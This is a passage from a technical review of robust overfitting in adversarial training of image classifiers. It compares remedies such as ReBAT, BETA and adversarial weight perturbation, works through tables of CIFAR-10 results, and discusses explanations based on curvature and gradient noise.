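Studies also differ on whether removing images with a large loss reduces robust overfitting. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues tried Co-teaching, in which two networks select training images for each other and leave out those with a large loss as probably mislabelled. Error under AutoAttack rose by only 1.1 points. But Yu and colleagues still saw significant overfitting after removing large-loss images. The results do not directly contradict each other, because Co-teaching differs from Yu and colleagues' experiment in other ways, including its use of a second network.

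The table compares the remedies on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255. The figures are robust errors under AutoAttack, in per cent, except for the rise, which is in percentage points.

| Source | Training method | Best | Final | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yinpeng Dong and colleagues | PGD | 52.26 | 58.16 | 5.90 |
| | Temporal ensembling | 49.41 | 50.38 | 0.97 |
| | Co-teaching | 50.40 | 51.51 | 1.11 |
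| Chengyu Dong and colleagues | PGD | 52.65 | 58.58 | 5.93 |
| | Tuned soft labels | 50.95 | 51.20 | 0.25 |
| Yu and colleagues | PGD | 52.01 | 57.92 | 5.91 |
| | MLCAT, multiplied loss | 71.88 | 73.07 | 1.19 |
| | MLCAT, perturbed weights | 49.30 | 49.68 | 0.38 |

Every remedy except the version of MLCAT that multiplies the loss ends training with a lower error than the best checkpoint of ordinary PGD training, so each improves on early stopping. Remedies based on opposite diagnoses work about equally well, so their success is probably weak evidence for which diagnosis is right. Temporal ensembling, soft labels and perturbed weights all make it harder for the network to become very confident about its training images, whether hard or easy.

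Failed remedies are not decisive evidence either. An earlier method that gave hard images more weight later proved vulnerable to stronger attacks, and Liu and colleagues took this as support for their account. But the version of MLCAT that multiplies small losses gives easier images more weight, and it is vulnerable too. The vulnerability may therefore come from reweighting itself, regardless of which images get more weight.

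A better test would vary an image's difficulty separately from whether the network fits it late in training. Researchers could rank the images by difficulty using one network, since the ranking carries over well to others, and train a second network normally until the learning rate drops. After that, they would skip updates for images whose loss is below a threshold, but only within one third of the ranking. Separate runs would apply this rule to the hardest, middle and easiest thirds, with the same number of skipped updates in each run. Applying it to the hardest third should prevent most of the overfitting if hard images are the cause, whereas the choice of third should matter much less if any closely fitted image does harm.

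Another run could fit the network to the hardest third of the images, but with softer labels that reflect how ambiguous each image becomes under attack. If mismatched labels are the cause, robust test error should stop rising even though the network still fits those images. If it still rises, something else about those images must be causing the rise.

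## Attack strength and the features learned late

Robust test error usually starts to rise soon after the learning rate falls. Hard images and mismatched labels don't explain this timing, because they are present from the first epoch. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that a smaller learning rate strengthens training relative to the attack. Two other explanations concern what the network learns from attacked images. One is that it stops using features that several classes share, and the other is that the usual attack maximises the wrong quantity.

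### How a lower learning rate could do harm

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a constant learning rate of 0.1, and its robust error stayed roughly level on both training and test images. Robust overfitting followed whenever they lowered the rate.

Chengyu Dong and colleagues did see overfitting in runs with a constant learning rate, but they used no weight decay, and leaving it out may have had the same effect as lowering the learning rate during training. Wang and colleagues used a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The two groups also trained different networks, so the comparison is inconclusive.

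Wang and colleagues argue that smaller updates let the network draw a more intricate boundary around individual training images, while the attack stays as strong as before. The network can then fit non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the class of ordinary images but that a small perturbation can add or remove. The harm comes in two steps:

1. The attack adds a cat-like pattern to a training image of a dog, and the network answers "cat". After the learning rate falls, the network learns to answer "dog" for this image, and so comes to associate the cat-like pattern with dogs.
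2. On a test image of a cat, more of the same pattern now counts as evidence for "dog". The attacker no longer needs to add features of another class.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the premise that these perturbations contain features of the wrong class. They collected attacked training images that the network misclassified, relabelled each with the network's wrong answer, and continued with ordinary training on this set. The network then classified more than 55% of clean test images correctly, compared with about 10% after training on random labels.

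They also took attacked images that the network had misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on them. The later networks classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly without learning-rate decay, but most of them with it. After the decay, the network could be fitting these images by using the dog's own features, without linking the cat-like pattern to dogs.

### Which classes the network confuses

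The two-step explanation predicts that if the attack often made the network mistake dogs for cats on training images before the learning-rate decay, the network should more often mistake cats for dogs on test images afterwards. Wang and colleagues found this correlation across pairs of classes. The correlation grew after the decay and stayed close to zero when there was no decay. Test errors also became more symmetric, with dogs mistaken for cats about as often as cats for dogs. Both patterns also appeared under cosine and linear schedules.

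A simpler process could produce both the correlation and the symmetry. Suppose that at a high learning rate the network is biased towards the answer "cat", so it misclassifies many dogs as cats and few cats as dogs. If a lower rate removes this bias, the network will misclassify fewer dogs as cats and more cats as dogs. However, this would not explain why the total error rises.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues strengthened non-robust features in the training images by perturbing the images to lower the loss, then trained the network for ten more epochs. The stronger these features were, the more robustness on test images fell, especially with learning-rate decay. But the added features belonged to each image's own class, so the experiment did not test whether the network links features to the wrong class.

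### Changing the decay and the attack

If a lower learning rate gives training the advantage, a larger drop in the rate should cause more robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues divided the learning rate at epoch 100 by factors from 1 to 20, and robust overfitting increased steadily as the factor increased.

They then varied the attack radius from 0 to 20/255. Robust overfitting increased up to a radius of about 10/255, then decreased. In their explanation, weak attacks add few non-robust features, and very strong attacks add features that the network cannot fit even at a low learning rate.

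This suggests strengthening the attack once the learning rate has fallen. The table shows results for ResNet-18s trained at radius 8/255 until the first learning-rate drop and at the listed radius afterwards. The evaluated networks use averaged weights, and the test attack is AutoAttack at 8/255. Errors are in per cent and the rise is in percentage points.

| Training radius after the drop | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Rise | Clean error, best |
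|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 50.1 | 56.2 | 6.1 | 16.5 |
| 10/255 | 49.1 | 53.9 | 4.8 | 19.3 |
| 12/255 | 49.0 | 52.3 | 3.3 | 21.8 |
| 14/255 | 49.7 | 51.5 | 1.8 | 26.1 |
| 16/255 | 50.4 | 51.5 | 1.1 | 30.5 |

Training with a stronger attack reduces the rise in robust error, but every final robust error is still above 50.1%, the lowest reached at the usual radius. Early stopping therefore works better than a stronger attack alone. The clean error nearly doubles across the table.

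### ReBAT

Wang and colleagues' main remedy, ReBalanced Adversarial Training (ReBAT), limits how closely the network can fit its training images. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the first drop lowers the learning rate from 0.1 to only about 0.067, instead of 0.01. ReBAT also keeps a running average φ of the weights θ, which it evaluates in place of the latest weights:

φ ← 0.999φ + 0.001θ

The training loss on an attacked image x then has two terms:

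ℓ(fθ(x), y) + λ · KL(fθ(x) ‖ fφ(x))

The first is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the current network's class probabilities are from those of the averaged network.

Weight averaging probably makes the small learning-rate drop practical, because averaging over many updates removes some of the noise that a high learning rate leaves in the weights. Without averaging, small drops produced a worse best checkpoint than the usual tenfold drop in Rice and colleagues' tuning runs.

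The next table gives errors under AutoAttack at 8/255. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Wang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its error under PGD on validation images, so the final checkpoint's error under AutoAttack can be slightly lower than the best checkpoint's.

| Dataset and network | Method | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Rise | Clean error, final |
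|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 52.49 | 57.69 | 5.20 | 15.33 |
| | ReBAT | 48.87 | 48.78 | −0.09 | 18.09 |
| CIFAR-10, 34-layer Wide ResNet | PGD | 48.06 | 54.13 | 6.07 | 12.96 |
| | ReBAT | 45.22 | 45.20 | −0.02 | 14.48 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD | 75.16 | 80.20 | 5.04 | 43.61 |
| | ReBAT | 72.40 | 72.71 | 0.31 | 43.21 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.71 | 85.81 | 3.10 | 51.30 |
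| | ReBAT | 79.46 | 80.21 | 0.75 | 52.08 |

In all four settings, ReBAT's final error is lower than the best error of ordinary PGD training, so it improves on early stopping. A second version, ReBAT++, also raises the training radius to 10/255 after the drop. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, its final robust error was only 0.17 points lower than ReBAT's, and its clean error was three points higher.

ReBAT also shrinks the robust generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 from about 35 points to 9. Much of the reduction comes from fitting the training images less closely. Robust training error was about 35% at the end of the ReBAT run, compared with below 20% after ordinary adversarial training.

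Most of the improvement comes from combining the small learning-rate drop with averaging. Without the divergence term, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 had a best error of 49.19% and a final error of 49.42%. With averaging but the usual tenfold learning-rate drop, the error rose from a best of 50.11% to 56.17% at the end of training.

Longer training can even improve robustness. When Wang and colleagues combined ReBAT with CutMix, which pastes part of one image onto another, the final robust error fell from 49.78% after 200 epochs to 48.68% after 500.

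ReBAT's success is weaker evidence for a contest between training and attack, because any explanation that attributes robust overfitting to close fitting late in training predicts the same benefit. Nobody has measured the strength of training and attack on a common scale. MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, showed a rise of only 0.7 points with the usual learning-rate drop and attack. Training may have been too weak relative to the attack, but without an independent measure of their strengths, we can only say this after seeing the result.

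### Features that several classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, distinguish class-specific features from cross-class features, which several classes share. Wheels, for example, help identify both cars and trucks. But they also raise the "truck" score for an image of a car, and the loss with a one-hot label penalises any probability given to "truck".

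Early in training, the loss is high and both kinds of feature reduce it. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on something only cars have, such as the shape of the roof. But wheels also distinguish cars from animals, so according to this explanation, relying less on them makes the network easier to fool.

Wei and colleagues measured the use of shared features in four steps:

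1. Attack the test images. For each image, multiply the value of every feature in the network's last hidden layer by that feature's weight in the score for the correct class.
2. Average these products over the images of each class, which gives one vector per class.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.
4. Add up the positive similarities over all ordered pairs of different classes. The total is the class attribution similarity (CAS).

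Suppose the three features are wheels, a car roof and a truck bed. If the vectors are (3, 1, 0) for cars and (3, 0, 1) for trucks, their cosine similarity is 9/10. If the network comes to rely on the distinctive parts, with vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), the similarity falls to 1/10.

The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Errors are in per cent and appear to use the same radius as training.

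| Radius | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Rise | CAS, epoch 10 | CAS, best | CAS, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 5.3 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| 12/255 | 61.3 | 65.9 | 4.6 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| 16/255 | 68.7 | 71.9 | 3.2 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 |

At a radius of 8/255, the average similarity across the 90 ordered pairs of classes fell from 0.28 at the best checkpoint to 0.10 at the end. Wei and colleagues found similar declines on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, under ℓ2 attack, and in a different type of network, a small vision transformer. At 2/255, where there was little robust overfitting, the similarity barely changed. It also changed little when the network learned from another network's soft predictions.

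Wei and colleagues expect robust overfitting to worsen as the perturbation radius increases up to 8/255, because a stronger attack makes using shared features add more to the training loss. Above 8/255, they argue, the network never learns as many shared features and so has fewer to lose.

The rises may be smaller at large radii mainly because those networks had less robust accuracy to lose. At 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%, a relative loss of 11%. The relative losses at 12/255 and 16/255 were similar, at 12% and 10%. The same explanation may apply to the decline that Wang and colleagues found above 10/255.

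CAS does not track robustness throughout training. At 8/255, CAS was higher at epoch 10 than at the end, but so was robust error (63.1% versus 57.5%). Ordinary training also produces low CAS values without serious overfitting. The fall in CAS after the best checkpoint could therefore be a side effect of fitting the training labels more closely. To show that this fall causes robust overfitting, researchers would need to preserve the shared features without softening the labels.

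Lee and Chung examined test images that the network classified correctly under attack at its best checkpoint but not at its last. At the last checkpoint, the network still recognised the clean versions. They concluded that robust overfitting leaves the meaningful features intact and makes the network sensitive to perturbations, probably because it has fitted non-robust noise. Their result fits Wang and colleagues' explanation better, but a network could also stop using some features, such as a car's wheels, and still recognise the clean image from others, such as the roof.

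### A model with three classes

Wei and colleagues also analysed a simple linear classifier for three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one feature with each of the other two. A feature that is present follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and an absent one is zero. The attacker can change every feature by up to ε.

The classifier gives weight w₁ to class-specific features and w₂ to shared ones. Its loss is the highest wrong score minus the correct score, plus a penalty of (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²). The weights that minimise the average loss are:

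w₁ = (μ − 2ε)/λ

w₂ = (μ − 2ε − σ/√π)/λ, or zero if this is negative

Both formulas subtract 2ε because the attack weakens the features of the correct class and strengthens those of the competing classes. The formula for shared features subtracts a further σ/√π because the loss always depends on the stronger competing class, which tends to be the one whose shared feature happens to be larger.

With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and λ = 1, a radius of 0.1 gives weights of w₁ = 0.80 and w₂ = 0.52. At a radius of 0.3, they fall to 0.40 and 0.12, and above about 0.36, w₂ is zero and the classifier ignores shared features. According to a second theorem, ignoring these features makes the classifier less robust. At a radius of 0.4, the correct class outscores a given rival under attack with probability 66% when w₂ is zero and 71% when the two weights are equal.

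In this model, minimising the attacked loss therefore does not minimise the attacked error. The model has neither training time nor a limited training set, so it doesn't describe robust overfitting. It cannot show that a network learns shared features and then abandons them, or that test error rises while training error falls.

### Attacking the margin instead of the loss

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) also starts from a mismatch between loss and error, and locates the problem in the attack. Gradient methods cannot optimise classification error directly, so they use cross-entropy as a smooth surrogate. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so it makes sense for the network to reduce it. But an attack that raises this bound may leave the error unchanged.

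Their alternative, the Best Targeted Attack (BETA), uses the negative margin for each wrong class j:

Mⱼ = f(x + δ)ⱼ − f(x + δ)ᵧ

Here f gives the class scores and y is the correct class. A positive value means that class j scores higher than the correct class. For each wrong class, BETA searches for the perturbation that maximises the negative margin, then keeps the one that gives the largest value. The network still trains on cross-entropy, so the attack and the training no longer optimise the same quantity. If each search finds the true maximum, BETA finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, but gradient searches on deep networks are not guaranteed to find that maximum.

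Robey and colleagues give an example with three class scores, (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). At the point (0, −1), the scores are (1, 0, 0), and the first class is correct. An ℓ2 attacker with a radius of 0.8 who maximises cross-entropy moves to (0, −0.2), where the scores are (0.2, 0, 0) and the prediction is still correct. BETA moves to about (0.57, −0.43), where the scores are (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) and the third class scores highest. Yet the cross-entropy loss is higher at (0, −0.2), 0.97 compared with 0.92, because both wrong classes score close to the correct one there.

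### The evidence for BETA

Robey and colleagues reported that training with BETA eliminated robust overfitting, which they called "an artifact of the use of improper surrogates". Robey repeats the claim in his doctoral dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024). The table gives robust errors in per cent for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. APGD is one of AutoAttack's self-adjusting versions of PGD.

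| Training attack | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, final | Rise | APGD, best | APGD, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 54.09 | 60.55 | 6.46 | 55.64 | 57.38 |
| BETA, 5 steps | 56.06 | 57.44 | 1.38 | 58.56 | 58.98 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 54.78 | 55.00 | 0.22 | 55.68 | 55.88 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 50.80 | 51.30 | 0.50 | 54.73 | 54.75 |

BETA training greatly reduced the rise in robust error measured with 40-step PGD, though the five-step version still had a rise of 1.4 points. It improved the best checkpoint much less. Under APGD, ten-step PGD and ten-step BETA training had almost the same best error, and 20-step BETA training lowered it by less than a point.

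The evidence covers one dataset, one network and one radius. The conference paper places the first learning-rate drop at epoch 100 but doesn't state the total number of epochs, so the claim may not hold for longer runs. Robey and colleagues did not run the full AutoAttack on the networks they trained with BETA. They used it only to test BETA as an attack on nine published networks, where the two attacks gave robust errors within 0.2 points of each other.

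The APGD results also need caution because they understate the rise in error for PGD training. For the final PGD-trained network, APGD found an error of 57.4%, while 40-step PGD, supposedly the weaker attack, found 60.6%. The true error is therefore at least 60.6%.

The PGD baseline was also weak. Its best checkpoint had an error of 53.3% under ten-step PGD, whereas Rice and colleagues reached 46.7% with a ResNet-18 and an attack with the same number and size of steps. The network trained with 20-step BETA still had an error of 50.0% under this attack. BETA kept robustness nearly constant, but at a lower level than a well-tuned, early-stopped network.

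On CIFAR-10, BETA runs nine searches per image, one for each wrong class, so ten-step BETA needs about nine times as many attack steps as ten-step PGD. Robey and colleagues did not compare BETA with a cross-entropy attack given the same computation. The smaller rise could therefore come from a more thorough attack rather than a better objective.

ReBAT provides evidence against the broader claim about surrogates. It removed almost all of the rise on CIFAR-10 while still using an ordinary cross-entropy attack, so that surrogate is not enough to cause robust overfitting. The surrogate is also in use from the first epoch, so it cannot explain the timing of the rise by itself.

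### Predictions that could separate the explanations

Under all three explanations, the network can keep reducing its training loss in ways that make it less robust on new images. None of the papers tests its explanation against the other two. Wang and colleagues had found that robust overfitting declines at large radii. Wei and colleagues discuss this finding, but they show only that shared features could also explain it.

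The closest thing to a test of Wei and colleagues' explanation is Wang and colleagues' experiment, which strengthened the attack after the learning rate dropped. Wei and colleagues' three-class model implies that a larger attack radius should make the network give up more shared features, which would worsen robust overfitting. In the experiment, robust overfitting decreased instead. This result is still consistent with Wei and colleagues' description of training, because a stronger attack keeps the loss high and the network abandons shared features only once the loss is low. Measuring CAS in these runs would show whether the network had kept its shared features.

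Training on only two classes, such as cats and dogs, would be a more decisive test. With two classes, cross-entropy rises exactly when the negative margin does, so PGD and BETA search for the same perturbation. Wei and colleagues note that features shared by both classes do not affect the choice between them, so forgetting those features cannot matter either. If ordinary PGD training still produced robust overfitting, neither the surrogate loss nor the forgetting of shared features could be a necessary cause. The explanations based on mismatched labels and on the contest between training and attack both predict that result. If robust overfitting disappeared with two classes but a ten-class run with the same number of images still overfitted, that would count against both of those explanations.

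## Curvature and gradient noise after the learning rate drops

Another explanation for robust overfitting concerns how fast the robust loss increases when the network's weights move slightly. This increase becomes steeper at about the same time as robust test error starts to rise. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a training method that counteracts the steepening, reaches lower robust error than early stopping. But the evidence that the steepening causes robust overfitting is much weaker.

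### Flat and sharp solutions

Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss at weights w₀. Along any one direction, the loss nearby is roughly

L(w) = L(w₀) + ½λ(w − w₀)²

where λ is the curvature. A solution is flat if λ is small and sharp if λ is large. The loss on test images has a slightly different shape, with its lowest point somewhere else. If that point is a distance s away and the curvature is the same, the test loss at w₀ is ½λs² above its minimum. With an invented shift of 0.1, a curvature of 10 adds 0.05 to the test loss and a curvature of 1,000 adds 5. Of two networks with the same training loss, the flatter one should therefore have the lower test loss. The same reasoning applies to robust loss, as long as the attack adapts to each new setting of the weights.

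A real network has millions of weights, so its curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them. Most studies track only the few largest eigenvalues.

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, moved the weights of a ResNet-18 along random directions and recomputed the robust training loss at each point. The loss surface stayed flat until the best checkpoint, at epoch 103, then became sharper as the robust generalisation gap widened. They found the same pattern on other datasets, with other networks and learning rate schedules, and under ℓ2 attack. Two earlier groups had found no such connection. According to Wu and colleagues, those groups computed attacks only once, for the original weights, and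 so underestimated the loss after the weights had moved.

A flat loss surface went with a small gap between training and test robustness, but not always with a low robust test error. Of the methods Wu and colleagues compared, early stopping gave the flattest surface and the smallest gap, but not the most robust network. The surface can be flat simply because the network has not learned much. The early-stopped network classified only about 60% of the attacked training images correctly, compared with about 80% after 200 epochs.

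### How AWP works

AWP adds a second attack to adversarial training. PGD perturbs each image separately, whereas AWP perturbs the weights once for a whole batch:

1. Attack the images with ten-step PGD, using the current weights w.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch's average attacked loss with respect to the weights. Take one step v in this direction, and limit its length in each layer to a fixed fraction r of the length of that layer's weights.
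3. Move to w + v and compute the gradient of the attacked loss there.
4. Go back to w and update it with the gradient from step 3.

Suppose a layer's weights have length 20 and r is 0.01, so v has length 0.2. Moving that far along a direction with curvature λ adds ½λ × 0.2², or 0.02λ, to the loss, on top of the effect of the slope. A curvature of 10 adds 0.2 and a curvature of 100 adds 2. Since training now minimises the loss at the perturbed weights, it favours solutions with lower curvature.

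The limit is relative because the absolute size of the weights is a poor guide to how the network behaves. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every prediction unchanged. Wu and colleagues also tried several steps for v and repeated rounds of both attacks, but one step and one round gave nearly all the benefit. This version makes training about 8% slower.

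Random perturbations work far less well than AWP's. They had to be as large in norm as the weights to flatten the surface as much as AWP did with r = 0.005, and at that size the network could barely fit its training images. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a random perturbation typically has only about 1/3,300 of its length along any particular sharp direction.

### Best and final results with AWP

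The table compares AWP with ordinary PGD training for ResNet-18s. It gives robust error in per cent under 20-step PGD, averaged over five runs, and rises in percentage points. The radii are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 128/255 for ℓ2.

| Dataset and norm | PGD, best | PGD, final | Rise | AWP, best | AWP, final | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 46.6 | 55.5 | 8.9 | 40.9 | 44.1 | 3.3 |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 33.1 | 35.0 | 1.8 | 27.4 | 32.3 | 4.8 |
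| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 47.2 | 55.6 | 8.4 | 44.6 | 45.3 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 30.9 | 34.1 | 3.2 | 27.3 | 27.9 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 72.8 | 79.2 | 6.4 | 69.3 | 69.7 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 58.7 | 64.7 | 6.1 | 54.4 | 55.3 | 0.9 |

In all six settings, AWP's final error is below the best error of ordinary training, so AWP improves on early stopping. AWP nearly removes the rise in error late in training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not on SVHN. Under ℓ2 attack on SVHN, the error rises more with AWP than without it, and stopping AWP training early would lower the error by almost five points.

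AWP raised clean error at the best checkpoint from 14.4% to 18.0% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attack, and by about two points on CIFAR-100. Clean error fell in the other four settings. The paper gives r as 0.01 for these results but as 0.005 in a second table with the same CIFAR-10 figures, so it is unclear which value was used.

AWP's gain is smaller under a stronger attack. For a 34-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, AWP lowered the best error of PGD training by 2.0 points under 20-step PGD and by 1.4 points under AutoAttack, from 47.4% to 46.0%. Added to TRADES, it lowered the AutoAttack error by 3.1 points, to 43.8%. Wu and colleagues reported AutoAttack results only for the best checkpoints, so these figures do not show how much AWP reduces the later rise in error under that attack.

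### Measuring flatness without being misled by scale

The largest Hessian eigenvalue is a poor measure for comparing networks. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) rescaled the weights of an adversarially trained network without changing its robustness. The largest eigenvalue was 1,990 before rescaling, 505 after they doubled the weights and 7,936 after they halved them. Both changes are close to the expected factor of four, because stretching a curve to twice its width divides its curvature by four. Stutz et al. also found no correlation between this eigenvalue and robustness.

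They replaced it with two measures that do not depend on scale. Both compare the robust test loss before and after a perturbation ν of the weights, with a new attack for the perturbed weights:

flatness = max over δ of ℓ(x + δ; w + ν) − max over δ of ℓ(x + δ; w)

The average-case measure is the mean of this difference over random ν, and the worst-case measure is the maximum over ν. As in AWP, the length of ν is relative to each layer's weights. Random perturbations could be up to half as long as the weights, but in the worst direction the loss already rose quickly at 0.5% of the weights' length.

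By these measures, networks became sharper as they overfitted. Training methods with lower robust loss also tended to produce flatter solutions, and this relationship was stronger for the average-case measure than for the worst-case one. That fits slightly poorly with the reasoning behind AWP, which targets the worst case. When Stutz and colleagues plotted the loss in adversarial weight directions, the AWP network looked particularly sharp.

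The correlation is also with robust loss, which can change without a similar change in robust error. In the main run, robust test loss reached about 4, mostly because of very confident mistakes. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.3. Label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain, reduced the rise in loss but had a smaller effect on error. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect confidence, since a very confident network has large losses when it is wrong, and its losses can also change a lot when the weights move.

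No measure of this kind seems to work everywhere. According to Xu and Zhang, *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, by Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), concluded that no single measure reliably indicates robust generalisation. Research on ordinary training supports this. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) evaluated 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and found none reliable in every setting. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) argues that modest changes in network size, optimiser or stopping point should affect a good measure no more than they affect generalisation itself, and recommends testing for this.

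### Training as a noisy dynamical system

Flatness measures describe one checkpoint at a time. Xu and Zhang, in work presented at a conference in August 2026, instead modelled how the weights move during training. Their starting point is stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the algorithm that most of these experiments use:

u ← κu + ∇L(w) + ξ

w ← w − ηu

Here L is the robust training loss, η is the learning rate and u is a running total of past gradients. The momentum κ sets how slowly old gradients fade from u. At the usual value of 0.9, each gradient eventually moves the weights 1/(1 − κ) = 10 times as far as it does in its first step. The gradient noise ξ is the difference between the gradient on one random batch and the gradient on the whole training set.

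If someone repeated a stretch of training many times with different random batches, the final weights would form a cloud around an average point. Xu and Zhang calculate the centre and spread of this cloud and use them in a PAC-Bayesian bound. The bound limits the average test loss of networks drawn from the cloud to their average training loss plus a penalty that grows with the distance between the cloud and a distribution chosen before training.

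The table lists the terms that vary during training. The cloud has centre μ and variance σᵢ² along the i-th Hessian eigenvector. Δ is the distance from μ to a nearby reference point, where the gradient is g and the Hessian is H. The constant β is about 224 in the CIFAR-10 calculations, and σ_P² is the variance of the distribution chosen beforehand.

| Term | Meaning | After the first drop in the learning rate |
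|---|---|---|
| L at the reference point | Robust training loss | Keeps falling |
| g·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ | Change in loss between the reference point and the centre | Roughly level, with a few spikes |
| ½Σλᵢσᵢ² | Extra loss caused by the spread, the curvature-weighted variance | Drops sharply, then rises |
| −(1/2β)Σ ln σᵢ² | Entropy term, a penalty for a narrow cloud | Jumps, then stays roughly constant |
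| (‖μ‖² + Σσᵢ²)/(2βσ_P²) | Penalty for large weights and a wide cloud | Small compared with the entropy term |

There is also a remainder for everything the quadratic approximation misses. Xu and Zhang attribute robust overfitting mainly to the third row.

### The cap on curvature

The learning rate limits how sharp a region the weights can settle in. Take a single direction with loss ½λw² and no noise. Combining the two update rules gives

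wₜ₊₁ = (1 + κ − ηλ)wₜ − κwₜ₋₁

If λ is too large, each update overshoots the minimum by more than the one before. In the borderline case, the weight jumps back and forth between a and −a. Putting these values into the equation gives ηλ = 2(1 + κ), so the updates are stable only if

λ < 2(1 + κ)/η

With κ = 0.9, the cap is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. A high learning rate therefore keeps training in fairly flat regions, and each tenfold drop lets training reach regions ten times as sharp.

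Xu and Zhang estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian after every epoch for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with learning-rate drops after epochs 100 and 150. They used power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian until it lines up with the sharpest direction, without computing the full matrix. Both the eigenvalues and the gradient noise along the corresponding eigenvectors stayed small before the first drop. Between epochs 100 and 150, the largest eigenvalues grew about fourfold and the noise variance about twofold.

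### A worked example in one direction

When the learning rate, curvature and noise have been constant for long enough, the cloud reaches a stationary spread. Its contribution to the bound along one direction is half of

λσ² = [η/(1 − κ)]γ / [2 − ηλ/(1 + κ)]

where γ is the variance of the gradient noise in that direction. The example below uses κ = 0.9 and invented starting values of λ = 10 and γ = 1. The growth in the third row is the growth that Xu and Zhang reported.

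| Stage | η | λ | γ | λσ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first drop | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.68 |
| After the first drop | 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Just before the second drop | 0.01 | 40 | 2 | 0.11 |
| After the second drop | 0.001 | 40 | 2 | 0.01 |

The first three rows match the pattern in robust test error, which falls quickly after the learning rate drops and then rises slowly. Smaller updates first shrink the cloud, then growing noise and curvature partly undo the benefit.

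Just after a drop, the cloud has not yet adjusted to the new learning rate, so Xu and Zhang use a transient formula that tracks its spread from one update to the next. In this example, the adjustment would take roughly fifty updates, about an eighth of an epoch, though it takes longer in flatter directions.

In the example, the first learning rate drop reduces ½λσ² by 0.31 but raises the entropy term by only 0.006, because the entropy term depends on the logarithm of the variance and has the small factor 1/(2β).

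### Ordinary training and AWP under the same measurements

In ordinary training on clean images, curvature also grew after the first learning rate drop, but after the second, both curvature and gradient noise fell almost to zero and stayed there. Xu and Zhang argue that this cannot happen in adversarial training, because a low robust loss requires high curvature in some directions.

At least part of the contrast has a simpler explanation. For cross-entropy with two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's output logit is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This curvature falls from 0.24 at p = 0.6 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Ordinary training ends with nearly every training image classified correctly and confidently, so its training loss becomes flat. An adversarially trained network still misclassifies many attacked training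 images at the end of training. Low curvature in ordinary training may therefore be a result of fitting the training data almost perfectly, rather than the reason the network generalises.

The theoretical argument for high curvature is also incomplete, so the measured growth in curvature is better evidence than the proof. For small ℓ2 attacks, the robust loss is approximately the clean loss plus ε times the length of the loss gradient with respect to the image. Differentiating this twice with respect to the weights gives the clean Hessian, an extra term that is never negative, and remaining terms that Xu and Zhang dismiss as negligible without bounding them. In their ℓ∞ version, only pixel values whose loss gradient is exactly zero contribute to the extra term, and these should be rare in a trained network.

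AWP suppressed the growth of both curvature and noise, consistent with its lower robust test error, but it also left a high robust training loss. Xu and Zhang concluded that AWP may penalise curvature too heavily, and suggested relaxing the penalty in the directions the network needs to fit robust features. Wu and colleagues had already seen an extreme case at r = 0.02, where the surface was flatter and the gap between training and test robust accuracy was smaller than at lower settings, but both accuracies fell.

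### Does the variance term explain the rise?

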